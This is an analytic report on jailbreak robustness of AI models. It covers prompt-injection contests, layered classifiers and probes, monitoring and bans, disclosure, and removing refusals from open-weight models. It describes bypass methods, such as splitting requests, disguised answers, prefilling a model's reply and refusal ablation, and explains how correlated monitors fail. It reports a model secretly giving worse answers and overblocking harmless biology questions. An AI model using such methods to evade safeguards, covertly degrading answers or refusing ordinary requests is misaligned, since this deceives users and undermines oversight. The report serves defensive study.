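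Many of the competition's attacks weren't jailbreaks in the usual sense. Some were indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. These succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An agent that follows a hidden instruction may still refuse to help make a weapon, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models respond to hazardous requests.

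A later competition on indirect prompt injections reached a similar conclusion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training method predicted its robustness better than its capability did. Attacks that worked on the most robust models worked on others 44–81% of the time, but attacks on less robust models rarely worked on more robust ones, which apparently failed in different ways. Gray Swan reran the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

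### Longer reasoning

Capability also includes reasoning through a request before answering, and developers can adjust how much a model reasons without retraining it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes models harder to attack. They gave the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini different amounts of time to reason, with no extra training against the attacks.

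On tasks with clear rules, more reasoning usually helped models resist attacks, and the attacks' success rates often fell towards zero. In one test, a web page contained the answer to a question along with instructions to output a particular word instead. In another, inserted text was meant to make the model give a wrong answer to a sum. More reasoning helped much less consistently against prompts that asked for harmful help, where attackers often found a wording for which an answer didn't clearly break the rules.

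Zaremba and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law to an unfamiliar case, but it can't fix loopholes in the law. This is a particular problem for dangerous biology, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question. The team also tested an attack that gets the model to reason less.

Later results were mixed. In the 2025 agent competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. But in Cisco's multi-turn tests, turning on reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast much harder to jailbreak.

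Differences in earlier training might explain why the gains vary so much. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when a model's training already covers the elements of an attack. In one experiment, a model that takes images as well as text gained little robustness from extra reasoning. After the researchers trained the part that processes images to resist attacks, extra reasoning helped significantly. If this holds generally, reasoning makes safety training more effective but can't replace it.

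More reasoning can even make a model less robust if attackers can read that reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open-weight models more robust, but only on the assumption that the reasoning stayed hidden. Without that assumption, it consistently made them less robust. A model might write out some of the harmful information in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning.

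### Capability or the developer's effort

The most capable models of 2026 include some of the hardest to jailbreak, but this does not show that capability protects them, because their developers also spend heavily on safeguards. Suppose two wealthy developers make models that score 90% on an exam and spend heavily on safeguards, while two others make models that score 70% and spend little. If jailbreaks succeed 1% of the time on the first pair of models and 30% on the second, capability will correlate almost perfectly with robustness, even if it has no effect on it.

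Developers' policies strengthen the link between capability and robustness. Companies that use capability thresholds add safeguards because a model has become more dangerous. Greater capability leads to robustness in these cases only because the company decides to add them, and another company might not.

OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 shows how hard it is for outsiders to separate the effects of capability and adversarial training on robustness. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions of it since GPT-5.2. Each new model was more capable than the last and had also been trained against an automated attacker, so a chart of robustness over those releases would show a steady improvement but not which change caused it.

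Comparisons that hold capability roughly constant are more informative, and they mostly suggest that robustness depends on the developer's effort. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted FAR.AI's search in biology but not in cyber, and the time experts needed in AISI's tests also varied widely between subjects for a single model. General capability can't explain these differences within the same model. Grok also became more robust in biology between versions 4.3 and 4.5, but not in other domains.

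Safety training doesn't always work as intended, though. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a version that had extra safety training. The templates' success rate fell only from 86% to 83%, and the automated search's rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training had used attacks written in ordinary language, while the search produces strings that don't resemble ordinary language. Spending on safety therefore isn't enough if the training doesn't cover the attacks a model will face.

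The data best support the view that capability gives a model some protection, particularly against weaker attackers, and helps it learn more from adversarial training. But capability alone doesn't protect a model reliably, and differences in training and safeguards seem to explain much more of the variation in jailbreak resistance among leading models. Nobody can yet say exactly how much more, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use for safety training. For the same reason, Panfilov and colleagues had to use exam scores as a stand-in for defensive strength.

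Whether the next leading model will be harder to jailbreak therefore depends on what its developer does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, is more capable than any model in the 2025 competition, but low-skill attackers still got past its built-in safeguards almost every time.

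## What layered safeguards add and what they cost

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much protection input and output filters add to a model's refusal training. They tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different protections on a sample of the prompts people had written to attack the model. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a version with no safety training and about 14% against the ordinary model. An input filter lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output filter lowered it to 0.5%.

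Refusal training therefore stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input filter stopped six in seven of the rest, and the output filter stopped three quarters of those that remained. The starting figure of 16% is probably low because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model that doesn't refuse no longer gave the harmful answer.

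### How each layer raises the cost

An input filter forces the attacker to disguise a request so that the model can read it but the filter can't. An output filter forces the attacker to have the answer disguised too, which can add to the jailbreak tax. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4. The model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other.

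Monitoring the model's reasoning is harder to get around. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI can usually jailbreak the model itself, but that the model then tends to describe the harmful task in plain text while it reasons. If a developer could have only one layer, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer. Gleave would next train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which improves its decisions and gives the monitor more to read.

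Probes don't make attacks much harder than a good filter would, but they need so little computing that a developer can run them on everything. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a small separate filter needs about 20,000 times as much computing per token as a probe on a mid-sized open model.

Bans limit how often an attacker can try, and fixing jailbreaks limits how long each one lasts. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but a developer can retrain a filter quickly once it knows about a jailbreak. Gleave compares jailbreaks to zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can use one quietly for some time, but heavy use gets it noticed and fixed. Anthropic runs stronger classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts, and pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

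### Layers that fail together

Suppose a developer has three layers of safeguards and each misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that none of the layers can read, and that the layers fail independently on the other 95%. Each layer still misses 10% overall if it misses about 5.3% of those other attacks. But the share of attacks that gets past all three is now:

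0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%

That is fifty times as many as before, although each layer performs just as well when tested alone. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would change almost nothing. A much weaker layer that misses 30% of attacks, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the total from 5% to 1.5%. Attackers also choose their attacks, so someone who discovers a disguise that all the layers miss can use it to get through on every request.

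Gleave thinks the failures of real safeguard layers are quite strongly correlated, even when the layers' designs differ. A well-built layer might catch 80% of attacks or more, but each further layer adds less, so a few strong defences are better than many weak ones. Gleave is particularly wary of probes, because they depend on the same internal activations as the model they protect. An attack that changes those activations could defeat both.

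More encouragingly, Cunningham and colleagues found that on real jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores were less correlated with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also worked better than combining the two filters. This is consistent with Gleave's concern that a probe may fail when the model's own refusals fail. It therefore seems better to use a probe alongside a separate filter than to replace the filter with it.

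### Anthropic's first filters

Anthropic has published two detailed papers on its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals.

To create training data for the filters, Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write questions and answers for every category on the list. They then translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. The filters are language models trained to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples. The output filter updates its score after every token, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

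Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, though nine answered more than six. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grader, by asking innocent-looking versions of the questions or getting very long answers that scored points for their length.

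The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the improved version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human attacks targeted the prototype, so they don't show how well the improved version would have held up. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

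### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the first filters. One split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, and the other made the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The team therefore built an "exchange" filter that reads the question and answer together. It needed 50% more computing than the old pair of filters, so they put a lighter filter in front and sent only suspicious conversations on to the exchange filter. The lighter filter can raise many false alarms because the conversations it flags are only checked again.

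In the final version, a probe screens traffic first and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate filter. The system then combines the two scores. People attacked each version in turn.

| System | Computing, relative to the older filters | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
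| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well supported. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. When the team ran it silently on a month of real traffic, it refused one request in 2,000.

The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weaker. At the old filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-filter system's rate, the chance of one or none would be nearly a half. The real uncertainty is larger, because one person's attempts aren't independent of each other and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

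The results also depend on how success is defined. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal only if it gets answers to all eight. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But the one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, would have met FAR.AI's 75% bar on those questions. Bounty hunters may also be weaker than the best attackers. They found no universal jailbreak of the two-filter system either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

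In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies had already developed specific countermeasures. The institute doubts that better filters alone will be enough, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. It ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. A researcher at a leading company also needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

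### Catching attackers before they finish

If a harmful project takes many requests, a developer doesn't have to stop every one. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris made this argument in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. Let q be the chance that the monitoring catches any one harmful request, and n the number of requests the project needs. The chance of catching the attacker before the end is:

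P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (q) and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts (n), the chance that at least one succeeds (P) is 99.4%. But if each attacker gets only one attempt, models no harder to jailbreak than those of 2023 might be safe enough.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed strict safeguards for biology. The developer would remove biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to people who had shown a passport. Several different monitors would check each request, and some would be given only part of the conversation so that one trick couldn't get past them all. People would review the most suspicious 0.1% to 1% of requests, and the developer would ban attackers and report them to the police.

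Human review helps protect innocent users from being banned. Suppose filters flag 50 of every 100,000 requests and one of those 50 is dangerous. A developer that banned people automatically would then ban 49 innocent users for every attacker.

The argument depends heavily on n, the number of requests an attacker needs. Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that a biological weapon takes hundreds or thousands, but acknowledge that a few very good answers might be enough. With ten requests, P, the chance of catching the attacker, falls to 40%. The number of attackers also matters. If 200 attackers each had a 0.6% chance of evading detection, about one would succeed. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore propose that the developer tighten its monitoring or withdraw the biology model once more than three police investigations are open.

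### Resold accounts and private jailbreaks

Resold accounts let people continue after they are banned. In the example above, an attacker with a 5% chance of being caught on each of 100 requests would lose five accounts on average. If each replacement costs $20, the attacker can expect to spend $100 on accounts instead of almost certainly failing. Anthropic blocks customers in China, yet Gleave says everyone they know there has a Claude account.

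Gleave suggests a deposit of perhaps $500, which a user would lose if banned before spending it. The five accounts would then cost up to $2,500. The deposit would raise costs even more for attackers still searching for a jailbreak. The automated search in the earlier example used about 990 attempts and cost $49.50 in fees. If one attempt in twenty led to a ban, the attacker would also lose around fifty deposits, or $25,000. A well-funded group could still pay that. Companies that resell access to many models also make it harder to link one person's requests, because the developer may not know who sent them.

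The formula assumes that every request is a fresh chance to catch the attacker, but a privately developed jailbreak that evades the monitors once may evade them every time. If there is a 50% chance that such a jailbreak evades all the monitors every time, the chance of catching its user can't exceed 50%, however many requests they make. Greenblatt and Shlegeris hoped that attackers would be banned before they could develop such a jailbreak, although they expected serious attackers to practise on copies of the system built from open models.

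Secrecy probably helps a small biological project more than mass cybercrime, because a few hundred requests spread over several months may never attract attention. Criminals attacking thousands of companies must use a jailbreak often enough that the developer will probably notice it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also think developers can tolerate more missed requests in cybercrime, where models mainly lower the cost of work hackers can already do. They think keeping damage below $100 million might only require stopping attackers before they reach 100,000 requests.

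### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

The first weeks of Claude Fable 5 showed that a developer can repair a jailbreak quickly, but that users' access can be badly disrupted in the meantime. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cyber safeguards, and on 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. By the end of the month it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it restored access on 1 July. The new filter also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

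The jailbreak may not have warranted this response. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one working exploit. But nobody outside the company had an agreed way to check the jailbreak's severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that government agencies set up a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity.

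Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered independent researchers a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, both companies required researchers to get into a bounty programme and sign an agreement that could keep them silent indefinitely, even after a fix. It was unclear whether researchers could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

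Some secrecy is justified, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But researchers who can't report a jailbreak safely may post it online or sell it. Public claims are hard for outsiders to assess. After a well-known jailbreaker posted apparent successes against Fable 5 on X, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts didn't show a jailbreak of its safety systems.

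Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their severity criteria and let researchers describe their findings after a fix or a deadline. Later, an independent clearinghouse could grade reports and alert every affected company at once, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already comes close, since anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay for reports.

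Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. The Fable 5 repair is a fairly strong counterexample, at least for a single technique and a company that already has good filters. A disclosure channel would do nothing about jailbreaks that only attackers know about, but those that researchers also find would be fixed sooner.

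### Wrongful refusals in biology and cybersecurity

A filter is harder to beat if it also blocks harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. With it, an attacker whose disguised request only partly fools the filter may get a borderline answer but nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

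These safeguards also block ordinary users' harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, as did Gleave's question about how sake is fermented. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which reduced these switches by about 85%. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak when it tested Fable 5 in July, but that result is weaker evidence about the narrower August filter.

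Anthropic can keep a wide safety margin in biology because relatively few of its customers need advanced help there. The boundary between safe and dangerous requests is also clearer than in some other fields. SecureBio, for example, has sorted biology topics into levels, from school lessons to questions a model should never answer. Legitimate and dangerous work still overlap, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design altogether, which makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research unless the company gives researchers special access.

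The same approach would be much more expensive in cybersecurity, because AI companies earn much of their money from coding. Gleave points out that writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's control of a computer, is not that different from writing an ordinary driver. Security professionals also test their clients' systems by breaking into them with the same methods criminals use. They have permission, but a filter can't reliably determine that from the request.

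Anthropic therefore divides cyber requests into four groups. It blocks plainly malicious work such as ransomware, and for now it also blocks riskier professional work such as writing exploits. It allows much of the lower-risk work, including finding flaws that other models can find, and tries not to block everyday tasks such as debugging. The line between the middle two groups moves as other models improve, so Anthropic has to revise the filter regularly.

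Blocking too much can also weaken defence. Gleave recounts that when one of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, closed models refused to help analyse the attack, so the investigators had to use an open-weight model. Vetted access for security professionals would help, but it brings back the problem of checking who is behind an account.

Hiding a safeguard is another way to limit wrongful refusals. Fable 5 originally gave deliberately worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that its changes to the filters might cause more false alarms. Users can't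 trust a model that may be secretly giving them worse answers, so the wider filter was probably worth the extra false alarms.

### How Gleave and Davies judge the contest

Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed help over many exchanges, after spending most of a decade's work on adversarial robustness arguing that attackers had it. This applies only to developers that use the right safeguards, and Gleave expects new safeguards to need about a year of development before they are reasonably robust. Breaking the best-protected models takes weeks of expert work, which Gleave thinks is probably not enough to stop a state or a rich criminal gang.

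The UK government described the roughly forty-fold rise in the time its experts needed as evidence that "huge strides are being made". In December 2025, Davies, whose team had measured the rise, credited companies' investment for the progress but said the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. Davies expected their attacks to keep growing more sophisticated.

Results from 2026 give Davies some support. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The earlier record was seven hours, although the subjects may have differed and the team probably had better tools by then. CNAS adds that the same institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to longer agentic work within days.

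Gleave and Davies are partly considering different attackers. The advantage Gleave sees for defenders can hold against most criminals and extremists even if Davies's team can still break every model. They would disagree about the future if attackers' tools became easy to share, because a novice could then easily use an automated attack that takes experts months to develop. Gleave's optimism is also limited to safeguards on the model itself. Better safeguards could give software companies time to repair their products, but in biology that time would have to go into vaccines and other public defences.

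## Weakly guarded and open-weight models

An attacker who gets nowhere with Claude Fable 5 can try Grok instead, or download a Chinese model and run it on rented computers. The cost of breaking any single model is therefore a poor guide to what dangerous help costs. An attacker who shops around pays only for the cheapest jailbreak among the models that are good enough:

cost of the task = lowest cost to jailbreak among models capable enough to do it

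Take three invented models, and assume for now that jailbreaking doesn't make any of them less accurate.

| Model | Capability score | Cost to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| X, hosted, strong safeguards | 90 | $50,000 |
| Y, hosted, weak safeguards | 70 | $200 |
| Z, open-weight | 55 | $10 |

A task that needs a score of 50 costs $10, because all three models can do it and Z is the cheapest to break. A task that needs 65 costs $200, and one that needs 85 costs $50,000. If X's developer doubles the cost of breaking X, only attackers with the hardest task pay more. If Y's developer instead matches X's safeguards, the cost of the task that needs 65 rises from $200 to $50,000. But a new open-weight model that scored 70 and cost $10 to break would lower that cost to $10, and neither company could prevent it.

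Differences this large are realistic, since FAR.AI's July prices ran from about $100 to more than $14,200 within a single domain.

The jailbreak tax can change which model an attacker needs. If jailbreaking Y lowered its score by a tenth, to 63, Y would no longer be good enough for the middle task, and the attacker would have to jailbreak X.

Attackers can also divide a project between models. Suppose a project takes forty harmful requests, and the developer of a strong model, X, has a 5% chance of catching each one. An attacker who sends all forty to X has an 87% chance of being caught. If a weaker model, Z, can handle 35 of them, only five go to X and the chance falls to 23%. A weak model can therefore make a strong model's developer less likely to catch an attacker, even when the attacker still needs the strong model for some requests.

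### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

Filters, monitoring and bans depend on controlling who can use a model and how. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained in July 2026. People can copy the model, share it and run it unmonitored on private machines. A company that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can fix its own hosted version and its next release, but not the copies people already have. By contrast, Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline in June and bring it back with a new filter.

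Refusal training comes with the downloaded model, but users can remove it. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on compliant answers. They can also use refusal ablation, which suppresses the internal activations associated with refusing. Either change is permanent, so the user doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request, and one skilled person can share the altered model with any number of unskilled ones. The jailbreak tax may also be small, since Nikolić and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned to answer lost little accuracy.

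Some closed models have a similar weakness because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. FAR.AI used such services to train jailbreaks into GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a Gemini model, according to *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. Developers still have some control because they can screen the training data or withdraw the service.

Running a large open-weight model costs money and takes some technical skill to set up. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $4 an hour per chip, renting those would cost $72 an hour, which many people can afford.

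Paying someone else to host an open-weight model is easier and often cheaper than using a closed one. AISI estimated the cost of a full-length attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, using the developers' advertised prices. An attempt would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. More attempts partly make up for a less reliable model, though each failure on a real network might alert someone.

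### How long the built-in refusals last

Testers usually need hours at most to jailbreak these models, while experts need weeks to jailbreak the best-protected hosted models of 2026. One of the attacks that Struppek and colleagues ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 150 minutes of an attacker's time, and the old public jailbreak that also worked took almost none.

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks when asked directly. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer for it, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, far above FAR.AI's 75% bar for a universal jailbreak.

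This kind of attack exploits the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, since a model rarely refuses once its answer has begun by agreeing to help. The developer of a hosted model can stop users from writing the start of an answer, but nobody can stop people who run a model on their own machines from doing so.

Evaluators have hardly needed jailbreaks for cyberattacks, so the cost of jailbreaking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 for this work was close to zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.)

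### What refusal training was holding back

If refusals are this easy to remove, the danger of an open-weight model depends mostly on the knowledge it contains. FAR.AI's study measured the "safety gap" in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It defines the gap as the difference between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do after someone removes them.

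The study combined two measurements. Accuracy came from WMDP-Chem, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. For compliance, the researchers took the questions that a safety classifier had flagged as dangerous, rewrote them as open-ended requests, and recorded how far the model went along with them. They then multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

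Larger models answered questions about hazardous chemistry more accurately, and fine-tuning or refusal ablation made them comply with most requests, so the safety gap grew with model size. As a hypothetical example, suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both a small model and a large one. If the small model's accuracy is 40%, its effective capability (accuracy times compliance) rises from 4% to 36%. If the large model's accuracy is 70%, its effective capability rises from 7% to 63%. Removing equally weak safeguards therefore adds 32 percentage points of effective capability in the small model and 56 in the large one.

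The product is only a rough guide to danger. It assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it complies with as on the multiple-choice questions, some of which it can get right by guessing. The researchers also used only two ways of removing safeguards and small sets of questions. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that making these models larger didn't make their refusals hard to remove.

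### How far open-weight models trail

How much help an attacker can get this way depends on how good the best open-weight models are. AISI measures how far they lag behind closed models by comparing the release dates of open and closed models that perform about equally well. The lag in cyber capability was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), AISI concluded that the lag had stayed broadly the same since July.

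| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Individual hacking skills | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Individual hacking skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months |

The last figure is the time from June to October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The weights came out in November, so people who wanted their own copy waited about five months. AISI treats the results on simulated networks as weaker evidence than those on individual skills, because it has fewer networks to test on. It also thinks its July figures slightly understate the open-weight models' capabilities, because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

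A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability when closed models are improving quickly. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, about the same as Opus 4.6 had in the spring, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The gap was larger on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

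In July, AISI couldn't say whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they have, at least on simulated networks. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, so the newest closed models are probably still well ahead.

These comparisons measure the full abilities of closed models, because UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards, which an ordinary attacker can't do. For someone who can't jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the most capable hacking tool may be a freely available model that is four months behind. In that case, a closed model's safeguards only keep attackers from using abilities that the best open-weight model lacks.

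The lag in general ability is less clear. In a July letter published with *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that open-weight models had almost caught up. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) also judged that Kimi K3 could compete with the latest American models. Both are judgments rather than measurements, and Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench show that a model can be competitive overall but far behind on a particular dangerous skill.

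AISI warns against applying its cyber figures to other subjects, so open-weight models may not lag by the same 4 to 7 months in biology. Even a much longer lag might not be very reassuring. If they were eighteen months behind in biology, the best open-weight models of December 2026 would match the closed models of June 2025. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections by then, although models of that generation made no detectable difference to the main outcome of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

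### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Some developers remove hazardous material from a model's training data so that the model can't learn it and later reveal it. They sometimes cite this filtering as a reason the weights are safe to publish, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

Filtering a model's training data protects better against tampering than any safeguard developers add to the finished model. Researchers have tried training models to resist later fine-tuning, for example by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning and penalising the model when it works. Others have consistently undone these protections within several hundred fine-tuning steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter language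 model. Teaching the model the missing knowledge took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps and 305 million tokens.

Undoing the filtering is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes about ten hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, or $50. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, so undoing the same filtering there would cost about $20,000 if the cost rose in proportion. This is a very rough guess. The cost could be lower because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, or higher because a larger model might need more data to recover. The attacker would also need a suitable set of hazardous texts and the skill to train on them.

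An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model to misuse it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. Filtering should therefore help most against novices, who don't know which papers to look for, and least against experts, who may already have them.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, tested filtering the training data of protein language models. These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights. The team trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the data and others on data that excluded either all viral proteins or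 those from certain groups of viruses.

Models trained without viral proteins were worse at modelling them but about as good on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. Scaling up from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about viral mutations by 0.196 on a correlation scale without filtering, but only by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, filtered models gained as much as unfiltered ones. This suggests that a larger model won't simply work out the missing biology from related data, which is encouraging for developers. However, most of the loss came from retroviruses, and predictions for some other virus families hardly changed.

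The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. This restored almost all the lost performance at every model size within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training. Fine-tuning the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Costs rose with size, so Maiwald and colleagues think they could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

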